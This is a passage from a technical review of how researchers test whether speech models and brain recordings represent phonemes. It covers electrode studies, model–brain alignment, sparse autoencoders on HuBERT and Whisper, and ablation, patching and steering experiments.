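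Mai and colleagues called an electrode acoustic if its responses to the taps in words like "writing" and words like "riding" didn't differ significantly from each other but both differed from its response to an ordinary [t]. They called it phonemic if it responded similarly to the "writing" tap and an ordinary [t], but differently to the "riding" tap. Of about 485 electrodes that responded to speech, an average of 190 were phonemic and 31 were acoustic across six frequency bands of brain activity. In the highest band, from 70 to 150 Hz, 111 were phonemic and 80 were acoustic. To estimate how many electrodes would qualify by chance, they repeated the analysis on 1,000 arbitrary sets of phones, and far fewer electrodes qualified.

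This is the most direct test of the phoneme as a category, since the two taps are supposed to be acoustically identical. However, they occur in different words and after different vowels. In many accents the vowel of "riding" is slightly longer than that of "writing", and the brain response to the tap can include some of the response to the vowel. The arbitrary sets may not reproduce such differences in context. Not finding a significant difference between two responses is also weak evidence that they are alike.

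A researcher could run a cleaner version of the experiment on a speech model by splicing one recording of a tap into both words and giving their vowels the same length. If a layer still represented the tap in "writing" as more like an ordinary [t] than the tap in the other word, neither the sound of the tap nor the length of the vowel could explain the difference.

### Where the dispute stands

Later results support the importance of acoustic onsets. *Speech and music recruit frequency-specific distributed and overlapping cortical networks* compared how well several kinds of brain activity encode loudness and onsets. Slow activity, from 1 to 9 Hz, encoded onsets significantly at more recording sites than any other pairing of activity and feature. Much of the MEG and EEG evidence on phonemes comes from similarly slow activity. The study used music as well as speech, and music has no phonemes,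 so such responses don't require phonemes.

Studies still differ in how much acoustic information they remove. *Distinct neural encoding of glimpsed and masked speech in multitalker situations* includes spectrograms and acoustic onsets in its baseline before testing phonetic features. *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* decodes phonetic features from MEG after removing what loudness and pitch can predict. This rules out at least the linear form of the loudness explanation for the four phoneme classes, but not an explanation based on the spectrum or its onsets.

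Acoustic onsets now seem unlikely to explain everything that phoneme features explain in these recordings, mainly because of the effects of attention and language exposure. The remaining effects may come from phoneme categories, but they could also come from expectations about syllables and words, or from acoustic features that nobody has yet included.

### Speech and audio networks as models of the brain

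A researcher can predict brain responses from the units of a trained network instead of from hand-chosen features. People call a layer "aligned" with a brain region if it predicts that region's responses well.

Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) made one of the broadest comparisons of this kind in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*. They tested nine public audio models, including wav2vec 2.0 and DeepSpeech2, and ten they had trained themselves. The brain data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures slow changes in blood oxygen. Two groups, of 8 and 20 people, had listened to the same 165 two-second sounds, such as speech, music and everyday noises. The baseline was a bank of spectrotemporal filters, similar in purpose to the Gabor filters.

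Most of the networks predicted the brain responses better than the filters did, though some well-regarded ones did substantially worse. Middle layers best predicted the primary auditory cortex, and deeper layers best predicted the areas around it. The results were similar in both groups and with representational similarity analysis.

Tuckute and colleagues trained some of the networks themselves, using the same two architectures for several tasks, which gives some evidence on whether training mattered. The task affected how well a network predicted brain responses to speech, music and pitch. Networks trained to recognise speech in noise also predicted responses better than those trained only on clean speech. The researchers suggest that noise may place similar demands on the brain.

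The study is now mostly of historical interest as a survey of models, since its public models predate the large versions of Whisper and WavLM. It also doesn't establish what gave the networks their advantage over the filters. For instance, a bank of linear filters doesn't compute acoustic onsets, so a network could have done better just by detecting sudden increases in energy.

### What the match consists of

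Shimizu and colleagues examined the match for larger models in a 2025 study of brain responses. They used electrocorticography, which records directly from the brain through electrodes, in nine patients being treated for epilepsy. The patients had all heard the same 30-minute podcast excerpt, and 1,268 electrodes were usable. The models were Whisper's encoder, HuBERT and WavLM, mostly in their largest versions.

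The researchers used six sets of features: the spectrogram features, the Gabor features, the probability that someone was speaking, the phones in the last half second, grammatical labels, and semantic features. For the semantic features, they had GPT-4 answer 56 yes-or-no questions about the meaning of each word. They then took the variance that a layer explained in the brain recordings and measured how much of it the six sets could also explain.

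The six sets accounted for more than 95% of the match between speech models and the brain in the earliest layers and more than 75% in the last. The paper concludes that simple, interpretable features explain most of the match. The sets include grammar and meaning, so these features aren't all acoustic. Later layers could still match the brain through linguistic structure, as long as the hand-made features describe that structure.

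The separate sets show more clearly how the match changes with depth. Each set explains some of the variance in the brain recordings, and the next table shows how much of that variance a layer could also explain.

| Model | Spectrogram, highest | Spectrogram, lowest in later layers | Phones, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 90% (layer 0) | 61% | 95% |
| WavLM | 80% (layer 0) | 73% | 96% |
| Whisper | 79% (layer 5) | 71% | 95% |

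The phone percentages rose sharply after the first layers and stayed high, while those for grammar and meaning peaked later. This resembles the layer profiles from probing. However, the phone percentages include variance that acoustics could also explain. The phone features count the phones in the last half second, so they also reflect speaking rate and pauses. More importantly, none of the six sets contains the onset features that outperformed phoneme labels in 2019. A weighted sum of spectrogram frames can't substitute for those features, because it can measure a change in energy but can't keep only the increases.

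Whisper's spectrogram figure falls only slightly with depth, even though what the layers represent changes considerably. When the researchers varied how much of the spectrogram they used, the match with the last 50 milliseconds declined from layer to layer, while the contribution of sound from further back increased. Later layers therefore lose detail about the latest sound but reflect a longer stretch of audio.

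The part of the match that the six sets couldn't explain grew with depth and with model size. It was largest in the superior temporal gyrus, next to the primary auditory cortex, and in the inferior frontal gyrus, which is involved in language. Shimizu and colleagues think it probably reflects complex, high-level representations. Some of it may be acoustic, though, because the comparison didn't include onset features.

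Their evidence for meaning is more specific. In part of the inferior frontal gyrus, the semantic features explained some variance that the other five feature sets did not, and the speech models accounted for about 40% of that variance. For HuBERT and WavLM, the effect increased as the models received up to five seconds of context, close to the 4.75-second maximum that the semantic features cover. This pattern wouldn't be expected from a brief acoustic feature. But the data come from a single podcast, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed other confounds.

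### Reading a layer's function from a brain region

Suppose a brain region responds only to loudness. Layer 2 of a model represents loudness, and layer 9 represents both loudness and whether each word is a noun. Both layers predict the region's response perfectly, so the match provides no evidence about nouns. If nouns also tend to be louder than other words, even a layer that represented nouns but not loudness would predict the response better than chance.

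The name of a brain region doesn't show whether a layer that matches it computes more than acoustic features. Researchers often associate the frontal lobe with later, more abstract stages of language processing, but *Parallel encoding of speech in human frontal and temporal lobes* reports that spectrogram-based models predicted fast frontal responses to speech well, with an average correlation of 0.39 and a maximum of 0.75, so a layer could match those frontal sites by representing the spectrum.

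Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain*, used fMRI recordings of eight people listening to hours of stories. They found that, in the smaller versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, the same layer best predicted activity in both the primary auditory cortex and the regions that process meaning. This is another problem for labelling layers by the region they match best, because that layer would be both "auditory" and "semantic". These models also lack the orderly correspondence that Tuckute and colleagues found across theirs, so it isn't a general property of speech networks.

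Moussa and Toneva then trained the models further to predict the fMRI responses. After this training, the last layers best matched the language regions, and linear probes also identified phonemes best from those layers. Training on brain data seems to have made phonemes easier to decode, although nobody had given the models phoneme labels. Training another copy to predict only acoustic onsets would show whether this improvement required anything specific to the brain.

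A match between a layer and a brain response is more informative if it remains after accounting for a strong set of acoustic features. Suppose a regression predicts the brain response from the spectrogram, its onsets and their recent history. If adding the layer improves the prediction, then the layer makes something readable that those features don't, and the brain response varies with it too. This is conditional probing with the brain response as the property. Nobody needs to name in advance what the layer might add, but a successful result doesn't identify it either.

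A poor match is even harder to interpret. The layer may compute something that the brain doesn't, or the brain may compute it too but the recording is too coarse to show it. Running an encoding probe on the layer itself is usually a more direct way to find out what it represents.

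## What changes when every unit can be recorded

An electrode picks up only the neurons near it, and a brain scanner averages over many thousands of them. When a brain study finds no sign of phonemes in a region, the neurons that respond to them may lie between the recording sites. In a speech model, a program can save the value of every unit for any sound, which removes several sources of doubt found in brain studies. Recording every unit also produces so many numbers that a researcher can nearly always find some unit that seems to respond to phonemes.

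### A brain and a network compared

| | Brain recording | Speech model | Effect on the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Some sites, or averages over many neurons | Every unit in every layer | An unrecorded area can't explain a negative result |
| Repeatability | Responses vary from one playing to the next | The same sound gives the same values | No noise ceiling |
| Sounds | Minutes or hours per listener | As many as computing time allows | Room for rare and artificial sounds |
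| Connections | Mostly unknown | All weights known | Researchers can calculate how each input frame affects a unit |
| Untrained copy | None | Easy to make | Separates training from architecture |
| Later access | Ends with the experiment | Anyone can download the same model | Others can check the same unit |

Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) has a similar list of reasons why an interpretability researcher's job is easier than a neuroscientist's. One is that networks often reuse the same weights in many places, which leaves far fewer distinct units to study. Olah puts the primary visual cortex at about 150 million neurons and the early part of a well-known image network at about 1,000 distinct units. Speech models reuse their weights over time, so the smaller wav2vec 2.0 transformer has 12 × 768 = 9,216 units, however long the recording is.

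Olah also recommends feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and adjusts the input step by step to make a unit more active. Whatever appears in the finished input is there because it raised the unit's activity. If a unit seems to detect [s] and the method produces only a steady hiss, the acoustic explanation is probably right. However, the result depends on the constraints researchers put on the adjustments as well as on the unit.

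The main benefit is that researchers can play the model thousands of edited or synthetic sounds, more than any listener would sit through. More natural speech helps less, because [s] and its hiss occur together in it, so researchers still can't tell which one a unit responds to.

### Unexplained variance without noise

Suppose a brain response r consists of a part s that depends on the sound and a part n that varies from one playing to the next. Even a perfect model of s can't predict n, so the highest R² it can reach is

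noise ceiling = Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(n)).

If noise makes up 80% of the variance, the highest R² a model can reach is 0.20, so a model with an R² of 0.15 has explained three quarters of the explainable variance. Researchers estimate this ceiling by playing the same sound several times, and the estimate also has some error.

A network gives the same values every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, as long as the researcher turns off the random steps that some models use during training. The ceiling for predicting a unit from the sound is therefore 1. If an encoding probe reaches an R² of 0.70, the other 30% also depends on the recording. The features may leave something out, the regression may be too simple, or there may have been too few frames to fit it. A researcher can check each of these by adding features, flexibility or data. (Decoding probes still have a ceiling below 1.)

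Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, describes being able to record every unit as a useful constraint. When a brain analysis leaves something unexplained, researchers often appeal to an unrecorded region, a chemical change in the brain or a shift in the animal's behaviour. Researchers studying an artificial network can't use these explanations, so any gaps in their account are the fault of the analysis. Lindsay concludes that recording technology was never the only obstacle.

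### Testing whether a property is absent

Recording every unit allows a much stronger kind of negative result. A researcher can change one property of the sound, keep everything else the same, and check whether any value in a layer changes. For example, if a word two seconds away from a given frame is replaced, that frame's values in the convolutional part of wav2vec 2.0 stay the same, provided the overall rescaling of the recording is held fixed. No probe could then recover the distant word from that frame.

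Such clean cases are rare above the convolutional part, because attention lets nearly any change in the recording affect every frame at least slightly. A whole layer may well retain everything in the recording in some form, by Pimentel and colleagues' argument. It is therefore more practical to claim only that a specified kind of probe can't read the property. A low score alone is poor evidence even for that, because the probe may have had too little data or too strong a penalty on its weights.

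If a probe finds no voicing in a layer, the researcher can plant a signal to test how weak a trace the probe could have detected. The researcher adds a small, known amount of a chosen direction to the layer's output whenever the consonant is voiced, trains the probe on the altered values, and finds the smallest amount it detects reliably. Suppose the probe can detect a planted signal that accounts for 0.1% of the layer's variance but finds no voicing in the unaltered layer. Any linear trace of voicing then probably accounts for less than 0.1% of the variance. The researcher should test several directions, because a signal is harder to detect in directions where the layer's output already varies a lot. Brain researchers can't do this nearly as precisely in living tissue.

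### Testing the methods on networks

Lindsay's main proposal is to use artificial networks to test the analysis methods of neuroscience. A researcher applies a method to a network, states what the results suggest about how the network works, and then runs the experiment that would best test that idea. If the prediction fails, the method has produced a plausible but false explanation. The best experiment is often impossible in an animal, but in a network the researcher can record and alter any unit or connection, and can even intervene during training.

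For speech, an analysis might suggest that a unit measures the delay between a consonant's burst and the start of voicing. The researcher could then synthesise syllables with delays from 0 to 100 milliseconds and predict the unit's value for each. This doesn't require knowing beforehand how the network works. Lindsay even counts not knowing as an advantage, because researchers who know the right answer may steer an analysis towards it without noticing.

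Neuroscientists often compare several candidate networks with brain recordings and treat the best match as the best model of the brain. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced the brain with an image network whose design they knew, and tested whether the usual measures would identify the candidate with the same architecture. The six candidates included convolutional networks, a recurrent network and a transformer. With one exception, the matching candidate had the same design and training data as the target but started training from different random weights.

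One measure was a ridge regression from a candidate's units to each target unit, scored by the median correlation. The other was centred kernel alignment (CKA), a close relative of representational similarity analysis. If X and Y contain the two networks' values, with one row per image, one column per unit and each unit's average subtracted, then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two networks arrange the images in the same way, up to rotation and overall scale.

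The regression picked the right architecture for most target layers but the wrong one for several. For some layers of ResNet18, a network without recurrent connections, a recurrent network scored higher. A neuroscientist with those results would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 had feedback loops. CKA always ranked the right architecture first, but sometimes by a narrow margin. Those comparisons used 3,000 units per target layer, and the margin grew when the researchers used every unit.

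This test was easy because it had no noise and the candidates included the right answer. The researchers roughly calculated that recording the same fraction of units as a typical single-neuron study would leave only 1 to 200 units per layer. When no candidate had exactly the target's design, the measures often couldn't even tell convolutional networks from transformers. For seven of one transformer's 24 layers, CKA showed no significant difference between the two classes.

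The choice of sounds or images also affects the results. The target was harder to identify with pictures of textures and noise than with realistic pictures, even for early layers. That comparison isn't quite fair, because there were only 135 texture and noise images and at least 3,000 images in each of the other sets. Still, a speech researcher who compares two layers using only tones and noise bursts could easily miss differences that appear with sentences.

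These results weaken any argument that uses a match between a speech model's layer and a brain region as evidence that the two work alike. They are less relevant to whether a layer represents phonemes. Two architectures can compute the same property in different ways, so a measure that can't distinguish the architectures might still detect the property correctly.

### A complete record can still be hard to understand

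Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that access alone brings much understanding. A programmer can define an image recogniser in fewer than 100 lines of code that people understand. After training, researchers have every weight and can compute any value inside the network, yet Lillicrap and Kording say nobody they know can explain how it tells a cat from a dog.

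They attribute this to how hard trained networks are to compress. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but no short list of rules gives strong play at Go, because any short list leaves out a great deal that still matters. An image recogniser also has to store countless details about the world, such as what balloons look like, and they see no reason to think a person could read a compact version of that. They recommend studying the architecture, the training objective and the learning rule, which are compact.

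Some of the best explanations of speech models come from studying how they are trained. For example, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 have different layer profiles mainly because HuBERT trains in several rounds, which researchers learned by changing the training rather than by reading weights. But we may still be able to answer questions about single properties of a network. A speech recogniser has to store tens of thousands of words, so a short description of all of them is unlikely, but a paragraph might be enough to describe how it handles the voicing of consonants. Deciding whether a layer computes more than a log-mel spectrogram requires even less, since it doesn't depend on explaining the whole network.

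### Searching thousands of units

The smaller wav2vec 2.0 transformer has 9,216 units, so testing each one for a response to each of 40 phones takes 368,640 tests. Even if no unit responded to any phone, the usual 5% threshold would produce about 18,400 false discoveries. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.00000014.

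Picking the best unit causes a similar problem. Suppose a researcher rates 100 syllables for stress and correlates the ratings with 9,216 units that are unrelated to stress and independent of each other. The best unit will typically have a correlation of about 0.4 in absolute value by chance. Scoring that unit on new recordings can show that the correlation was luck. A brain study with 50 electrodes has the same problem on a smaller scale.

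With enough data, nearly every unit passes a significance test. On 230,000 independent frames, a correlation of 0.005 is significant at the 5% level, although it accounts for only 0.0025% of the variance. (Real frames overlap and resemble their neighbours, so the correlation needed for significance is higher.) The size of an effect beyond the acoustic baseline is therefore much more informative than its p-value. An untrained copy of the model provides another check. If 60 units in a trained layer respond selectively to a phone and 45 do in the same layer of the untrained copy, training can't account for much of the selectivity.

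### Selective units that may not matter

A common measure of selectivity is

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b),

where a is a unit's average response to its preferred class and b its average response to everything else. A unit that averages 0.9 for [s] and 0.1 for other phones has a selectivity of 0.8. Neuroscientists have relied on such measures for decades, partly because they could often record only one neuron at a time.

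Lindsay reports that several studies of artificial networks found single-unit selectivity to be far less important than this tradition suggests. Strong selectivity was sometimes associated with worse performance. This is plausible because a weighted sum can recover a property spread evenly over 100 units as easily as one carried by a single unit. A highly selective unit may also have little influence on later layers, and testing this requires changing the unit's output while the model runs.

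A unit that appears selective for [s] may be responding to any high-frequency hiss, including a kettle's. This is easy to test when every unit can be recorded, because researchers can run the model on many hours of non-speech recordings and listen to the sounds that activate the unit most.

### Sparse autoencoders

A layer can also represent more properties than it has units. Take a layer with two units and three sounds that rarely occur together.

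| Sound | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Laughter | 1 | 0 |
| Sneeze | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Alarm | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Each sound has its own direction, and the three directions are as far apart as they can be in a plane. Neither unit stands for any one sound. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. Looking at the units one by one would give a confusing picture of it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions. It is a small network that researchers train on a layer's outputs, and for a frame x it computes

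f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

The encoder turns the layer's units into a much longer list of numbers f(x). People usually call these numbers features, but "latents" avoids confusion with acoustic features. The function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the frame as a weighted sum of directions, one per latent. Training usually minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Ω(f(x)),

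where the first term is the reconstruction error and Ω grows as more latents become active.

In the example, the encoder can multiply the frame by each of the three directions and set negative results to zero. Laughter gives (1, −0.5, −0.5), which becomes (1, 0, 0), and the decoder rebuilds it exactly. If a sneeze interrupts the laughter, the units are (0.5, 0.87) and the latents become (0.5, 0.5, 0). The correct two latents are active, but each is half the size it should be. The method relies on such overlaps being rare.

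An SAE's training objective does not reward finding the directions that the network itself uses. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) review 138 studies, mostly of language models, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, and distinguish meeting the training objective from finding those directions. The results can also depend heavily on the settings. In one artificial test that they describe, an SAE recovered 98.4% of the known directions with 20 active latents, but 23.4% with 50. They also warn that an inactive latent does not necessarily mean the information is missing, because a network's representation of a property may be divided among several latents or absorbed into a more specialised one. For example, a "vowel" latent might stay inactive on the vowel of "see" because another latent covers it.

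### AudioSAE on HuBERT and Whisper

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained SAEs on every encoder layer of HuBERT and Whisper, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Their detailed analysis covers the 12-layer versions of both models. Each SAE expands a layer's 768 units to 6,144 latents. They kept only the largest values in each batch, leaving an average of 50 latents active per frame, instead of adding a sparsity penalty.

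A search for single latents that pick out a labelled type of sound found them for laughter, sighing and sneezing in both models, but found no reliable ones for animal sounds or breathing. HuBERT had latents for whispered speech in layers 1 to 5, the best with an F1 of 0.6. The vocal folds don't vibrate during whispering, which changes the spectrum a great deal, so it's not surprising that such early layers detect it. A probe on a log-mel spectrogram might detect whispering just as well.

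Two latents in HuBERT's layer 11 marked the beginning and end of speech. The researchers identified them by averaging the mel spectrograms around the moments when each latent was active. For the first latent, the energy came after the centre of the average, and for the second it came before. A detector of rising or falling energy would produce the same pattern. Both latents were much more active in speech than in music or other sounds, which is evidence that they were not pure energy detectors. Comparing them with the onset features from the brain studies would have been a more direct test.

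Aparin and colleagues labelled a latent with a phoneme if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the frames in which the latent was active. They counted a new frame as correct if at least one active latent had the right label. The last layer reached 92% in Whisper and 89% in HuBERT. These figures are hard to interpret because many latents are active at once and only one has to be right. With 39 phonemes and random labels, a frame with 10 labelled latents would count as correct 23% of the time, and a frame with 50 would 73% of the time. Requiring a single predicted phoneme per frame would be more informative.

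In recordings of five speakers saying the names of letters, a classifier could recognise a vowel from only one or two of HuBERT's SAE latents. But the information was spread across many more, and the researchers had to hide about 1,150 latents, or 19% of the total, from the classifier to make the letter "A" nearly unrecognisable. Finding a latent that reveals a vowel is therefore no reason to think the layer stores information about the vowel there. One or two of HuBERT's original units were also enough to recognise a vowel, so the SAE wasn't needed to find a compact signal.

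When the classifier had the standard penalty on large weights, hiding only 160 to 400 latents seemed to erase a vowel, but without the penalty it took more than 1,000. Aparin and colleagues conclude that the penalty can make a classifier miss information that is still there. This is a good reason to distrust a claim that information is absent when it rests on a single penalised classifier. The unpenalised classifier was also unreliable, because there were more latents than training examples.

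### How stable the latents are

If a second SAE, trained on the same layer from a different random start, finds different latents, the first set may be partly arbitrary. Aparin and colleagues matched latents by the frames in which they were active:

overlap = (frames where both are active) / (frames where at least one is active).

A latent counted as recovered if its overlap with some latent in the other SAE exceeded 0.5. Two latents each active in 100 frames would have to share at least 67 frames to pass.

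According to the paper's summary, more than half of the latents are consistent between random starts. But its detailed counts, converted here to shares of all 6,144 latents, show this only in the later layers.

| HuBERT layer | Speech | Everyday sounds | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 4 | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| 7 | 48% | 37% | 41% |
| 10 | 70% | 44% | 55% |
| 12 | 51% | 30% | 37% |

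Some latents may never have been active on these recordings, so the shares could be higher among active latents. For Whisper, the paper compares only an early stage with the final stage of the same training run.

Fewer than 3% of HuBERT's latents had a match in the same layer of Whisper. At layer 1 this is weak evidence that the models differ, because even two SAEs on HuBERT rarely had matching latents there. At layer 12, about half of the latents matched between the two HuBERT SAEs, so the low match with Whisper suggests that the two models organise sound differently.

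Stability doesn't show that a latent goes beyond acoustics. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that recurrence between runs doesn't validate a latent's meaning. A latent that only tracked loudness would probably recur reliably. Aparin and colleagues used neither an acoustic baseline nor an untrained control. Their average spectrograms show what a latent responds to, but not how much of its activity the spectrogram could predict. Regressing each latent on stacked log-mel frames and onset features would measure this. Another test would be to train an SAE directly on stacked spectrogram frames and count how many of the model's latents also appear there.

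The same gap affects their comparison with the brain. They used EEG from 19 people who each heard 15 minutes of an audiobook, and tested 1,000 latents from each model against a single electrode. They chose the time delays on one part of the data, tested them on another and corrected for the number of tests. About 1.5% of HuBERT's latents and 1% of Whisper's were significantly related to the EEG. Many of these latents were active mostly on particular vowels. But the regressions contained no acoustic features, so loudness could explain this result too, as Daube and colleagues found for phoneme classes.

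### Interpretability scores on random networks

Each layer has thousands of latents, so researchers often have a language model describe them. Aparin and colleagues used an audio captioning model and a language model to describe what activates a latent. Some labels were specific, such as "ringing alarms" and "guitar playing", but a latent for the syllable "ba" was labeled "a man is speaking".

There is a standard way to score descriptions of SAE latents in text models. A language model reads examples that activate a latent and writes a description. It is then given new examples with some words marked, and uses the description to judge whether the marks show where the latent was active. Good scores may not show that the SAE has found something the network learned.

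In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of text models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models, the same models before training, and copies with the trained weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's vector, so no word had a consistent representation.

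In many settings, the random models scored nearly as well as the trained ones, and only the noise control scored close to chance. The gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrower in the larger ones. The SAEs also often reconstructed the layers of trained and random models about equally well. This is probably because a random network still gives each word a fairly distinct pattern. A latent that responds only to the word "cat" is easy to describe, and it can appear in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score can't show that SAEs find more in trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more there.

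They did find a difference between the trained and random models when they calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, latents at every depth tended to respond to only one or a few words.

The figures may not carry over to speech, where the input is a continuous waveform rather than a list of words, but the risk is at least as great. An untrained speech model could easily produce a latent that responds to high-frequency hiss, and "active on [s] sounds" would describe it well enough to earn a good score. In the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, a description counts as strongly supported only if it also holds up on difficult counterexamples, which for this latent would include steam, static and a whispered "sh". A rough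 equivalent of the word-spread measure would be the share of each latent's variance that stacked log-mel frames can't predict, calculated at every layer for both the trained model and an untrained copy. If that share rose with depth only in the trained model, the rise would be much better evidence of learned computation than readable descriptions.

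## Testing by intervention whether the model uses what was found

A unit can track something that no acoustic feature predicts and still have no effect on the model's output. To test whether it has an effect, a researcher has to change the unit's value while the model runs. Almost any large enough change will alter the output somehow, so the result has to be compared with that of a comparable change that should have no specific effect.

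### Readable but without effect

Suppose a layer has two units, and the next stage multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0. If the second unit encodes the speaker's sex, a probe on this layer identifies the sex perfectly, but no later computation depends on it. Exact zeros are rare in real networks. More often, skip connections keep a property readable even though the output stage gives it almost no weight.

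In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, linear probes identified the speaker's sex from Whisper, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 with F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.94. The researchers then shifted the representations of male speakers towards the female side at one layer of wav2vec 2.0. This raised the share of these clips that a probe on the next layer labelled female from 8% to 99.9%, but the word error rate barely changed, from 36.76% to 36.88%. At the last layer, the probe labelled 41% of the clips female with the shift and 40% without it, so the later layers had undone nearly all of the shift.

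In 22 selected tests of this kind, for sex, age and accent, no push lowered the word error rate by as much as 0.7 percentage points. So a large change in a probe's output can leave the model's output almost unchanged. The recognisers may still use these properties, because a push in another direction or at another layer might have had more effect.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a unit's contribution, usually by setting it to zero. If the unit normally varies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero gives the later layers a combination of values that never occurred in training. Setting it to its average, 5, removes the information it carries about the current sound but keeps its typical level.

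A researcher can also remove a direction that involves many units. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies how a language model settles on an output language, uses

h′ = h − ((h − μ)ᵀd) d,

where h is the layer's output, μ its average and d a direction of length 1. Afterwards every input has the same value along d, and everything perpendicular to d is unchanged.

Suppose a researcher ablates units that a recogniser may use for voicing. The basic control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen units, several times over. These should come from the same layers and be about as active as the original units, because ablating a unit that is almost never active has little effect. It is just as important to check for general damage by testing the model on a second task that shouldn't depend on voicing.

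| Units ablated | [b] and [p] confused | [b] and [d] confused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% |
| 50 "voicing" units | 22% | 5% |
| 50 random units | 5% | 5% |
| The 50 most active units | 30% | 31% |

Removing the most active units has the largest effect on voicing, but it damages everything else just as much. Only the second row is evidence that the model uses particular units for voicing. If ablation has no effect, the model may still use a property, because other units can carry the same information, as AudioSAE's latents did for vowels.

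### Patching between two recordings

Activation patching replaces a layer's values instead of deleting them. The researcher runs the model on a recording of "bat" and saves a layer's output, then runs it on "pat" and inserts the saved values at the same layer. If the transcript changes to "bat", the inserted values contain whatever distinguishes the two words at that layer. Because these values come from a real recording, they are less likely than zeros to push the model into an unnatural state.

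The patch transfers every difference between the recordings, so the speaker, the sentence and the timing should match as closely as possible. Another recording of "pat" is a good control, because inserting its values should not change the transcript. If a louder "pat" also turns the transcript into "bat", the patch may be transferring loudness.

*Represented but Ignored* paired clips of the same speaker saying the same or nearly the same words with different emotions. It swapped the model's internal values between the clips at one late layer, at the position where the answer was about to begin. The paper tested four audio-language models on one collection of acted speech, using two pairs of emotions in both directions. All 16 swaps moved the answer towards the emotion of the clip that supplied the values. In the two most responsive models, the log-odds changed by 3.3 to 5.2, which multiplies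 the odds of that emotion by at least 27. In the least responsive model, the change was at most 0.6, which less than doubles the odds.

Where the researchers patched the model limits what this shows about how it derived the emotion from the sound. They chose the layer from which the model's own output stage could best decode the category, and the values there probably already contain much of the coming answer. Swapping them will change the answer almost regardless of how the model derived the emotion. Patching the audio frames in earlier layers would reveal more.

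A stricter test specifies the new output in advance. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) uses a model that repeats sequences of phonemes. It edits the encoder's output with changes intended to replace one phoneme in the sequence, and the edit succeeds only if the unchanged decoder produces the new sequence. The researchers first confirmed that the model could repeat both sequences without any edit, and they also ran the edits in reverse. General damage is very unlikely to swap one phoneme for a chosen alternative and leave the rest of the sequence intact, so the test also partly checks for damage.

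### Steering along a direction

Steering adds a fixed vector to a layer's output:

h′ = h + αv.

The vector v is often the difference between the average outputs for sounds with and without the property, as in Choi and colleagues' work on WavLM. The coefficient α sets the strength of the intervention.

The usual control is to replace v with a random vector of the same length. *Steering the Language Axis* does this in a layer of 2,048 units, where a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to v. This is a somewhat weak control because a layer's output usually varies much more along some directions than others, and a random vector mostly points where the output hardly varies. The later layers may therefore not respond to it.

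*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* recommends three further controls. One is the difference between two groups with shuffled labels, which follows the directions in which real recordings differ. Another is the difference between two halves of a single class, such as two groups of male speakers. The third is the opposite of v, which should have the opposite effect. The study used none of these systematically, so its results don't show whether its few small improvements depended on the chosen directions. The largest improvement was for 36 Spanish speakers of English, whose word error rate under HuBERT fell from 11.96% to 11.27%.

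Steering can also look more successful than it is. In one test in *Represented but Ignored*, steering raised the share of angry clips that Qwen2.5-Omni recognised as angry from 37% to 100%. But in such tests, strong enough steering also changed the model's answers for some clips from the other class. Adding the same vector to every clip makes the model more likely to answer "angry", but doesn't necessarily make it better at telling angry voices from neutral ones.

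### Reading Whisper's encoder through its decoder

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, applied several of these methods to the large version of Whisper and to Qwen2-Audio, which combines the same encoder with a language model. One method, the Encoder Lens, skips the encoder's upper layers. It applies the encoder's final normalisation to an intermediate layer's output and passes the result to the decoder, which generates text as usual.

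The experiment covered 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. Up to about layer 22 of 32, Whisper mostly wrote nothing or only punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, it sometimes wrote a grammatical phrase that began like the recording but ended differently. For example, one speaker said "Yes, I need repose", and from layer 26 the decoder produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". From layer 27, the text became repetitive in about 60% of the samples. Only the last two layers gave fluent, correct transcripts.

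Earlier layers of the encoder may also contain the words. The decoder learned to read the final layer, so it may fail on an earlier one that holds the same information in another form. The text it writes can also have little to do with the layer it is given. With Qwen2-Audio, the phrase "Kids are talking by the door" turned up at some layer for 390 of the 400 recordings, whatever the language. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised it from an emotion dataset. Passing random noise to the decoder in place of the encoder's output would show which phrases it writes by default.

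### Patching Whisper with noise

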